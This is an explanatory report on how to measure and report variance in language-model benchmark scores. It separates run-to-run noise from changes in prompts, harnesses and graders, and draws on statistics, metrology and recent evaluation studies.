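# Reporting variance in language-model benchmarks: separating repeated runs from changes in the evaluation setup

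## What a benchmark score is and what can make it vary

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model does some kind of work, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model got right. Papers often add a second number after a "±" to indicate how far to trust the score. For example, a table might give a model's score as "72 ± 5" with no explanation of the 5.

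The team may have run one unchanged setup five times and found that the scores spread by about 5 points. A reader can then expect the next rerun on that team's machines to score roughly 67 to 77, but can't tell from these runs how a different prompt would change the score.

Or maybe the team tried five setups, with different prompts or different software around the model, and ran each one once. The 5 then roughly indicates how far another lab's score might differ if it chose its own reasonable setup. Rerunning the same setup may well change the score much less, so the 5 is a poor estimate of that variation.

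The team may instead have run the test once, on about 80 questions, and calculated the 5 with a formula. The main concern is then that another 80 questions of the same kind would have produced a different score. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, raises this concern when it asks whether the winning model may have had a lucky set of questions.

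The figure of 5 is also realistic. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI agent 23 times through the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, with the same setup each time. The scores averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a gap of 18 tasks.

### From one question to a score

An *item* is a single question or task in a benchmark, such as "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. How many minutes does the journey last?" A benchmark's builders could have chosen different items. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes this point about a coding benchmark of 200 items. If its builders had picked 200 other problems, the ranking of the models would have been slightly different.

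A *harness* is the software that gives the model each item and any tools, then collects its answers. It wraps the question in a prompt, which may include worked examples or a request to reason step by step. According to the Stanford chapter, changing the order of the examples or switching from multiple choice to open answers can change how models rank. For agents, the harness includes the *scaffold*, the program that loops between the model and its tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the harness the "evaluation harness" and the scaffold the "agent harness", and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together.

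Next the model writes its answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random this pick is. At 0 the software takes the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of picking less likely ones. In OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces, the setting runs from 0 to 2 with a default of 1 (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*). One different token early on can change the rest of the answer, and when an agent takes a wrong action, it affects many later steps.

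Even at temperature 0, a model's output often varies between runs. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, warns that this happens, for instance, because the provider processes many users' requests in batches. Providers also differ in how they serve nominally the same model. Some store its weights at lower numerical precision, which can change what it is able to do.

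If the model answers "2 hours 15 minutes", a grading program that searches for "135" marks it wrong, though a human would mark it right. Where answers are too varied for such programs, evaluators often use a *judge*, a language model that grades answers, but judges are not consistent. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge at temperature 0 changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items it graded again. LiveMCPBench's default judge can vary even more, because in every run it writes a new list of key points for each task and then grades against that list. The 5.4 points that Vaghasiya and colleagues measured therefore combine changes in what the agent did with changes in the grading, and the 23 totals are not enough to tell which mattered more.

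Finally, the harness combines the grades into one number. With one attempt per item, this is a plain average. With several attempts, someone has to choose a rule for combining them, and different rules can give different but equally correct figures for the same agent. For example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three, as Anthropic calculates, and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three.

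A *run* is one pass of a model over all the benchmark's items. The *configuration* is the full set of choices for that run: model version, prompt, temperature and other decoding settings, harness, computing resources and grader. (Usage differs. NAAIMES calls a single attempt at an item a "trial" and a whole set of evaluations a "testing run".) Sampled tokens, batching and the judge's grading vary from run to run even when the configuration is fixed, while the prompt template changes only when someone edits it.

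Some faults are the same in every run, so a "±" will not reveal them. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer-service task in which the agent correctly quoted $708 for the customer's remaining flights. The grader checked for "1628", a total that included flights the customer had asked to cancel, so it would fail a correct agent on every rerun.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

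Suppose the five reruns behind "72 ± 5" scored 65, 69, 73, 76 and 77. Their mean is 72. Their distances from the mean are −7, −3, 1, 4 and 5, and the squares of these distances add up to 100. Dividing by 4 gives the *variance*, 25. The divisor is one less than the number of runs, to correct for estimating the mean from the same five scores. The square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*, 5 points, which describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean. More runs would estimate it more precisely but would not, on average, make it smaller.

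The *standard error* measures how much an estimate, here the mean of five runs, would typically vary if the team repeated all five. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so here it is 5/√5, or 2.2 points. With 20 runs it would be 1.1.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the experiment, captures the true value 95% of the time. With plenty of data, it is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only five runs, the standard deviation is itself an imprecise estimate, so the usual correction (Student's t distribution) raises the multiplier to 2.78, which gives an interval of 72 ± 6.2.

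The same five scores can correctly be reported as "72 ± 5", "72 ± 2.2" or "72 ± 6.2", and without a label, readers cannot tell what the number after the ± means. Arawjo (2026) says in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies that draw error bars mostly show one standard error on either side. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to read it as nearly certain to do so.

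The "true value" here is the average score this one configuration would reach on these items over endless reruns. A thousand reruns would shrink the interval to almost nothing, but they would not show how another prompt would affect the score.

### The binomial standard error

A team that can afford only one run can still calculate a standard error, because the items supply repeated observations. Count each item as 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not, and let p be the probability of a 1. The variance of one such result is p(1−p). Averaging N independent results divides the variance by N, so the standard error of the score is

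√(p(1−p)/N).

For p = 0.70 and N = 500, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because it shrinks with the square root of N. At 72% and 81 items, the standard error is 5 points, so a single run can produce the table entry "72 ± 5".

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies the formula by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes this pool from the fixed benchmark. Whether a team should care about the pool or only the benchmark depends on the claim it wants to make.

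The formula also fails in ordinary situations. It assumes that items are independent, but questions about the same passage are not. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that standard errors of this type, and the usual intervals built on them, understate the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items.

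### Variances add, standard deviations do not

The binomial standard error includes variation from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers in a single run. Miller separates the two for a benchmark where the model's probability of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The choice of questions contributes a variance of 1/12 per item and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/4. With 500 items, the standard error is 1.3 points from the questions and 1.8 points from the answers. Because variances add, the combined standard error is 2.2 points rather than 3.1.

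This is the general rule. When sources of variation are independent, their variances add. Their standard deviations do not, so to combine them one squares each, sums the squares and takes the root. (Sources that move together need an extra term, the covariance.)

The rule explains why setting the temperature to 0 is a bad way to get a more precise score. In Miller's example, the items are true/false questions that the model answers in one token. At temperature 0, the model always gets an item right if it used to get it right more than half the time, and always gets the rest wrong. The variance from answering falls to zero, but the variance from the choice of question rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the old total. A single run is therefore no more precise than before, and averaging over repeated answers no longer helps.

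Suppose the team that ran five setups once each had setups whose long-run averages vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that rerunning any one setup gives a standard deviation of 3. The five published scores would then have a standard deviation of about √(16 + 9) = 5 points. If the team reran each setup many times and averaged the results, the 5 would fall to about 4. It is an easy mistake to subtract 3 from 5 and expect 2, but the variances add, not the standard deviations. The team can't estimate the 3 and the 4 separately from one run per setup; it would need repeated runs within each setup.

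### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes *repeatability* from *reproducibility*. Repeatability is how closely measurements agree under the same conditions. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the field's official international vocabulary, requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time. Reproducibility, as JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* defines it, is how closely measurements agree when conditions change. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* gives the example of other operators at other locations. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) argues to machine-learning researchers that neither term is very informative unless a report lists which conditions changed and which stayed the same.

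Repeatability corresponds directly to *run-to-run variance*, the variance of the score over repeated runs of one unchanged configuration. Reproducibility corresponds less closely to *configuration variance*, the variance of the expected score over different configurations of the same model. Under the laboratory standard ISO 5725, whose formula appears in *Metric Hub* (2026), reproducibility variance is the variance between laboratories plus the repeatability variance within them. Configuration variance leaves out the repeatability variance. In the example of the five setups, the standard deviations are 3 points for repeatability, 4 for configuration and 5 for reproducibility.

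Machine-learning writers use "reproducibility" to mean different things. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found a "bewildering range" of terms with conflicting meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so a "reproduced" result is now one that a different team obtained with the same experimental setup. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) adopts the US National Academies' definition, consistent results from the same data and methods, which is close to what a metrologist would call repeatability. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) use the word to mean holding the model constant. The "Reproducibility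 Analysis" in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (2026) consists of three reruns at temperature 0, so it measures repeatability, as do the 23 runs of LiveMCPBench.

Dalla Pria and colleagues stay closer to metrology. They put 15 questions about bird flu to two chatbots, asking each question 30 times in the original wording (repeatability) and 30 times in each of five rewordings (reproducibility), and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. GPT-5 was significantly more consistent across rewordings than across plain repeats. The scoring method can explain this surprising result. They compared single answers with each other for repeatability, but for reproducibility they averaged the 30 answers to each rewording and then compared the averages, which removes most of the run-to-run noise. Their reproducibility score is therefore related to configuration variance, and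 under the ISO definition GPT-5 could easily have been less consistent across rewordings than across repeats.

From here on, this report uses "reproducibility" in the metrological sense, meaning how closely scores agree when stated parts of the evaluation change, including the team that runs it. "Repeatability" means how closely scores agree when the same configuration is rerun within a short time. The short interval matters for language models because a company can change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. A team that reruns its own script three months later may think it is measuring run-to-run variance when the configuration has changed.

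## Deciding what claim the score is meant to support

An error bar describes how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value, so researchers can't calculate it correctly until they specify which value they are estimating. Statisticians call this value the *estimand*. For the same results, the correct error bar can be narrow for one estimand and wide for another.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 100 true/false questions. Model A gets 50 right, model B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. On these 100 questions B is better, and the error bar is zero because every rerun gives the same two scores. But if the claim is about questions of this kind in general, a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better. A could easily get 45 or 55 on another 100 questions, since the standard deviation is 5.

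Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow the idea of an estimand from international guidelines for clinical trials. They have the evaluator start with the purpose of the test and its subject, which may be a model or a whole system. The estimand then has four parts: the population of tasks, the way of collecting and handling the data, the metric, and the rule for combining results. If the population is vague, even a simple comparison can have no answer. On a test of following formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B scored 88% to Mistral 7B's 80% on easy questions, but 36% to Mistral's 45% on hard ones. If the test has only these two kinds of question, Llama scores higher overall only if more than about 53% of them are easy. More data would make all four percentages more precise but wouldn't determine which mix is right.

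### These exact items or similar items

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, define two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential items similar to those. (Their report comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its number is NIST AI 800-3.)

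Accuracy on the benchmark itself is sometimes the right target. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are public and a set of important open problems that someone wants solved. The same applies when a team checks whether a software update broke anything on its own test suite. Usually, though, people want to know about more than the items in the benchmark. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* puts it, we report the number "because we expect it to generalize".

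Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). The usual method calculates the standard error from the spread of the item results. NIST reports that the resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

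The spread of results across items includes differences in difficulty. A fixed benchmark has the same hard items in every rerun, so they don't make the score vary between reruns. They do matter for generalized accuracy, because another draw of items could contain more hard ones.

In the earlier calculation for 500 items, which used the variances from Miller's example, the combined standard error for generalized accuracy is 2.2 points. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is 1.8 points, because it includes only the randomness of the answers. Averaging ten answers per item lowers these to 1.4 and 0.6 points. Further repeats would bring the benchmark figure close to zero, but the generalized one can't fall below 1.3 points without more items. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes.

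Keller and colleagues also try a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a kind of regression common in other fields. A simple version assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1−p)), equal the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and that the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. When the assumptions fit, the GLMM gives about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as plain averaging, with narrower intervals.

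It also gives a difficulty for every question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. It also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. Some of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. So for the same number of questions and answers, the table score is the more precise measure of benchmark accuracy, though it depends more on which questions the builders happened to include.

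The narrower interval requires more assumptions than plain averaging does. Evaluators should check those that can be tested against the data, because the interval may be too narrow if the assumptions are badly wrong.

No statistical model can correct for how the builders chose the items. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmark items are generally not a random sample of any real-world population, and that the relevant population depends on the use. They also found that results on different items are correlated, partly because some items are similar in meaning, and that accounting for this can change the ranking of models on major benchmarks. Generalized accuracy is therefore best read as accuracy on more questions from the same builders using the same methods. A company that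 cares about its own customers' questions needs a sample of those questions.

### One configuration or a range of them

The team also has to state which configurations the claim covers. It may cover only the exact setup the team ran, or the model's performance across a stated range of setups, such as the prompts a competent user might write. Combined with the choice of items, this gives four possible claims. The last column of the table continues the earlier example, in which scores had a standard deviation of 3 points between reruns and 4 between setups. It includes an assumed standard deviation of 2 points from the choice of items and treats the three sources as independent.

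| What the claim covers | Example sentence | Variance the error bar must include | Standard error of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| These items, this configuration | "With this prompt and harness, the model averages 72% on these questions." | Run-to-run | 3.0 points |
| Similar items, this configuration | "With this prompt and harness, the model gets about 72% of questions like these right." | Run-to-run and item-sampling | 3.6 points |
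| These items, a range of configurations | "Across prompts a competent user might write, the model averages 72% on these questions." | Run-to-run and configuration | 5.0 points |
| Similar items, a range of configurations | "Across such prompts, the model gets about 72% of questions like these right." | Run-to-run, item-sampling and configuration | 5.4 points |

The team has to describe the range of prompts, because the variance depends on it. Ten rewordings of one instruction may hardly change the score, while prompts that range from a bare question to a request for step-by-step reasoning may change it a lot.

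The reliability of an agent benchmark's ranking can depend heavily on whether it ranks complete systems or the underlying models. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks and estimated a *reliability* between 0 and 1 for each ranking. Reliability is the variance from real differences between the competitors, divided by that variance plus the error variance that could change their order. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each consisting of one model in one scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models.

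The low figures arise because some scaffolds suit some models better than others. This advantage matters to someone choosing a complete system, but it is error for someone ranking the models alone. Even running infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks cover so few scaffolds. Nine of the benchmarks have only two or three each, which also gives little evidence of how scaffolds in general behave, so the exact figures for models should be read with some caution.

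The importance of a setup effect also depends on whether the claim is about a ranking or a level of performance. A scaffold that adds 5 points to every model's score leaves their order unchanged, so a team comparing models within that scaffold can ignore the effect. But a team that reports one model's score as its general level of performance has to account for those 5 points.

### Fixed and random factors

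In statistics, a *factor* is anything that can differ between measurements, such as the prompt or the judge, and its *levels* are the values it can take. A factor is *fixed* if the evaluator chose its levels on purpose and the claim is only about those levels. It is *random* if the levels in the experiment are a sample from a population and the claim is about the population. For a random factor, the error bar includes the differences between levels and gets smaller when the evaluator averages over more of them. For a fixed factor, the evaluator reports the result at each level or names the one level used.

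Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random, and judges and temperature as fixed. Evaluators could just as well have written "Choose the correct answer" as "Select the right option", and they usually want a result that holds for either. But they usually pick a specific judge for a reason and don't want to generalise to all possible judges. Messing compares temperature to the dose of a drug, where a trial that gives patients 10 mg and 50 mg is designed to measure the effect of each dose.

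Prompt wordings count as a sample from one population only if they all test the same thing. Messing therefore requires them to share the task or rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. If one prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning while the others ask for an immediate answer, it belongs in a separate factor.

Whether a factor counts as random depends on the claim, so a judge can be random too. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) and asked how reliably a single judge from such a panel could rank them. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the reliability could not exceed 0.600 however many questions were added, because more questions don't reduce the disagreement between judges that favour different systems. But the nine included a deliberately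 weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate served by another provider. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.798. So a team that treats judges as random has to say which judges it would accept, just as it has to say which prompts. If the claim is only about scores from one named judge, this disagreement doesn't belong in the error bar, but then the claim doesn't extend to the scores another judge would give.

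### Which setup shows how good a model is

People can accept all of this and still disagree about which configurations a claim about "the model" should cover.

One answer is to give every model the same setup. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that so many choices can affect a score that any two scores are hard to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own evaluations with consistent settings for all models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro when they shared a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. In a table that mixed the two setups, differences between the harnesses could easily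 determine the ranking.

Even an identical setup can be unfair, because the prompt format or the tools may suit one model better than another. The ranking holds only for the setup that produced it. Zhang and colleagues cite a case where adding one search tool to an otherwise identical setup reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often look for each model's best performance instead, a process called *elicitation*. METR (2024), an organisation that runs such tests, tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model and scaffold, and to separate "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from real limits. The case for this is strong when underestimating a model is the more serious mistake, because someone may find a better prompt after release and uncover an ability the evaluators missed.

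But the score then also depends on how hard and how skilfully the team tried. The UK AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. If a team spends a month on one model and a day on another, the difference in scores partly measures the team's effort. Picking the best result also inflates the score. If five setups are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

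NAAIMES recommends tuning the setup on one set of items and reporting the score on another. As a starting point it suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This removes the exaggeration but makes the score less precise. A benchmark of 500 items would have only 100 to 150 left for the final test, and at a score of 70% the binomial standard error would rise from 2.0 points to between 3.7 and 4.6. (NAAIMES adds that a very large benchmark doesn't need to give up so much of its data to tuning.)

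Averaging over many reasonable setups avoids both the arbitrary standard and the uneven effort. It also gives developers less to exploit. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, Messing estimates that a design planned to average out such variation narrows the possible range of gaming by roughly 43%. However, someone has to decide which setups are reasonable and how much each should count, and the average may not describe any setup that people would use. On a small version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% with a scaffold built for coding and 12% with a general-purpose one. The average is 29%, but a programmer who has tried both will use the coding scaffold.

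Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same agent score as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a fact about the agent as a whole. They argue that only the last reading is well defined, which supports treating the model and its setup as one system. The argument is strong for a buyer, who will use both together. It also fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that benchmarks rank complete systems reliably.

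But such a score may reveal very little about the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common type of commercial harness that carries out every critical step itself and leaves the model to fill in templates. With such a harness, average scores are high and the models tie. A developer who wants to build a different product around one of those models can't use the tied scores to choose between them.

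These views conflict mainly when people expect one score to serve every purpose. A hospital buying a finished product needs the score of the whole system, while a government checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs the model's score under the best elicitation. The guidance that NAAIMES published in July 2026 makes a similar distinction. Evaluators should always grade every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, because otherwise a difference between graders can look like a difference between models. They should also hold prompts and settings constant if they want to know how a particular prompt works with different models. If they want to know what each model can do, they may adapt the prompts and settings to it, as long as they record the changes. The guidance leaves the special problems of agents to other documents, although the choice of harness makes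 it harder to decide what to hold constant when testing them.

With a large enough budget, a team can support more than one kind of claim. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran up to four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses, repeating every task four times. It also tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in their makers' own harnesses, Codex CLI and DeepSeek Harness. The runs in the general-purpose harnesses support claims about the models across those four harnesses, and the two extra pairs show how complete systems perform on the same tasks. Each benchmark's original grader scored every model and harness pair.

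## Measuring how much a score varies when nothing is changed

All four claims in the table above need an estimate of run-to-run variance. A team gets one by running the same configuration several times and calculating the standard deviation of the scores. In doing so, the team can easily change something by accident or repeat only part of the evaluation.

### How to repeat a run

The team first fixes the whole configuration, including the provider and any time and token limits. It should also send the same number of requests at once in every run, because a heavier load can cause more timeouts. The provider can affect the score even when the model's name stays the same. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) put 100 questions about compass directions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 90 times through Microsoft's interface and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were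 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

Each run has to generate new answers and grade them again. If the harness reuses answers from a cache, the model will look more consistent than it is. Regrading one saved set of answers is still useful for measuring how much the judge's grades vary. If regrading gives a standard deviation of 1 point and complete reruns give 3, the judge accounts for about a ninth of the run-to-run variance.

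*Socio-Foundation* (2026), a paper about simulating how individual people behave, evaluated one trained model five times on the same 1,300 test cases. Each run generated new answers and new scores, with the seed, prompts and scoring settings unchanged. The paper reports these as 6,500 evaluations of 1,300 distinct cases, not as 6,500 independent cases. Treating repeated evaluations as independent cases can make an error bar wrong by a factor of two.

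Finally, the team should save the result of every item in every run. The total scores are enough to calculate the standard deviation, but the item results give a better estimate when there are few runs. They also help to find faulty items. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) proposes this as one use of the share of correct answers to each question.

### Why scores still differ at temperature 0

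A model's score can vary between identical runs even at temperature 0, where in principle it should answer the same question the same way every time. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, running every combination ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. On some tasks the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 88% of the college mathematics questions right at least once in ten runs, but only 44% right every time. It didn't give the same word-for-word response in all ten runs to any of these questions.

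The models are old now, but the suspected cause of the variation is still present. Llama 3 8B gave identical results every time when run locally without the usual speed optimisations. This suggests that much of the variation comes from how companies serve models.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common for running language models. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is one of the first two numbers added, each small number is too small to change the total, which stays at 1.

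A model's calculations contain huge numbers of such sums, and the chip may add the terms in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). The batch size varies with the load on the server. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Willison (2025) quotes, considers this variation the main reason that nearly all model services are nondeterministic. One team's score can therefore depend slightly on how many other customers are using the service.

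The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the software chose "have" instead, and the model continued from a different text.

To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's score had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.2 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and 1.0 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. When the model ran in FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was zero.

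These figures describe differences between hardware setups. A team with its own machines can fix the GPUs and batch size, so for that team the differences are configuration variance. A customer of a hosted model usually can't see or control the GPUs and batch size, which may change between runs, so for that customer the differences are part of run-to-run variance.

Evaluators can remove most of this variation, but doing so slows computation. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's software makes results independent of batch size on one type of GPU, but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. Results can still differ between GPU types, which the paper's own method, ReproFuse, is meant to prevent.

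Some evaluations would vary between runs even if the arithmetic were perfectly repeatable. A web page that an agent uses may load slowly, or the agent's program may finish just before the time limit in one run and just after it in the next. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, submitted models' programs to LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and 7.3% failed for taking too long. They point out that identical code can get a different verdict when resubmitted. An inconsistent judge also adds variation.

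### How much extra runs help

With item-level results, a team can calculate what repetition will gain. Let p be the probability that the model gets a particular item right in one run. Two quantities are needed:

- σ_b² is the variance of p between items. It is large when the model nearly always gets some items right and nearly always gets others wrong.
- μ_w is the average of p(1−p) over the items. It is large when the model's result on each item is unpredictable.

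Suppose the team runs each item R times and averages the results. For a given item, this average has a variance of p(1−p)/R around p, which comes to μ_w/R for a typical item. If the items are a sample from a larger pool, p also varies from item to item, with variance σ_b². The two variances add. The score averages N independent items, which divides the total by N:

Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

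This variance applies to a claim about similar items. For a claim about these exact items, the variance is μ_w/(NR), without the σ_b² term.

For a benchmark with N = 500, σ_b² = 0.16 and μ_w = 0.05, the standard error of one run on these exact items is √(0.05/500) = 0.010, or 1.0 point. This is also the run-to-run standard deviation. The standard error for similar items is √(0.21/500), or 2.05 points, where 0.21 is σ_b² + μ_w. This matches the earlier binomial figure for a score of 70%, because 0.70 × 0.30 is also 0.21. The last column of the table shows the result of mistakenly treating all the team's answers as independent.

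| Runs | Standard error, these exact items | Standard error, similar items | Standard error if all answers are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.80 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.79 | 0 |

With five runs, the pooled figure of 0.92 is half the correct value for similar items and double the correct value for these exact items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two models are compared and every rerun produces identical results. The reruns add no information, but a test that counts them as new data can make any difference between the models look arbitrarily significant.

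Zhou and colleagues found errors of this size in real data. They tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. In the median case, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for similar problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems themselves. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 59.6%, with a pooled 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for similar problems and 4.1 points for the 99 problems.

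When the intervals accounted for how scores would vary on similar problems, most of the leaderboard's order was uncertain. In 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models, including those within the top three, the data couldn't establish at the 95% level which model was better.

More runs would not have narrowed the interval for similar problems much. By the formula, going from one run to infinitely many divides the variance by 1 + μ_w/σ_b², which Zhou and colleagues estimate at 1.05 to 1.71 across models, with a median of 1.34. More runs can therefore narrow the interval by at most 23%, and by at most 14% for the median model. The gain is small because, on average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. But the sampling temperature was only 0.3, and the limit would be higher on a benchmark with more problems that a model sometimes solves.

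In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) seem to reach a more favourable conclusion about repetition. They ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems. Averaging three runs reduced the standard error by only about 5%, but in 10 of 12 slices of the data, a single run ranked at least one pair of models differently from the three runs combined. These findings are compatible because repetition settles the order of the models on these particular problems but gives little information about other problems. The comparison also makes three runs look more reliable than they are, because it treats their combined ranking as the correct one.

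### How large the variation is for agents

Small differences between runs have more time to grow when a model works as an agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, which produced 60,000 *trajectories*, or complete records of an agent's attempt at a task.

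The highest and lowest of each configuration's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is better for comparisons with other studies because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of runs. If an agent's score rises by 2 points in a single run after a change to the agent, the rise could easily be due to chance.

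One example shows how a small difference can change the result. The model Qwen3-32B attempted the same task in Django, a web framework, twice at temperature 0. The two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for a particular class in one attempt and to check the source code in the other. In the first, it searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

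Bjarnason and colleagues found that the spread was never smaller at temperature 0 than at the usual setting, and was sometimes larger. The evidence that it was larger is weak, because a standard deviation from ten runs is imprecise. For normally distributed scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. But temperature 0 clearly didn't remove the variation. It also changed what the team was measuring, because the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

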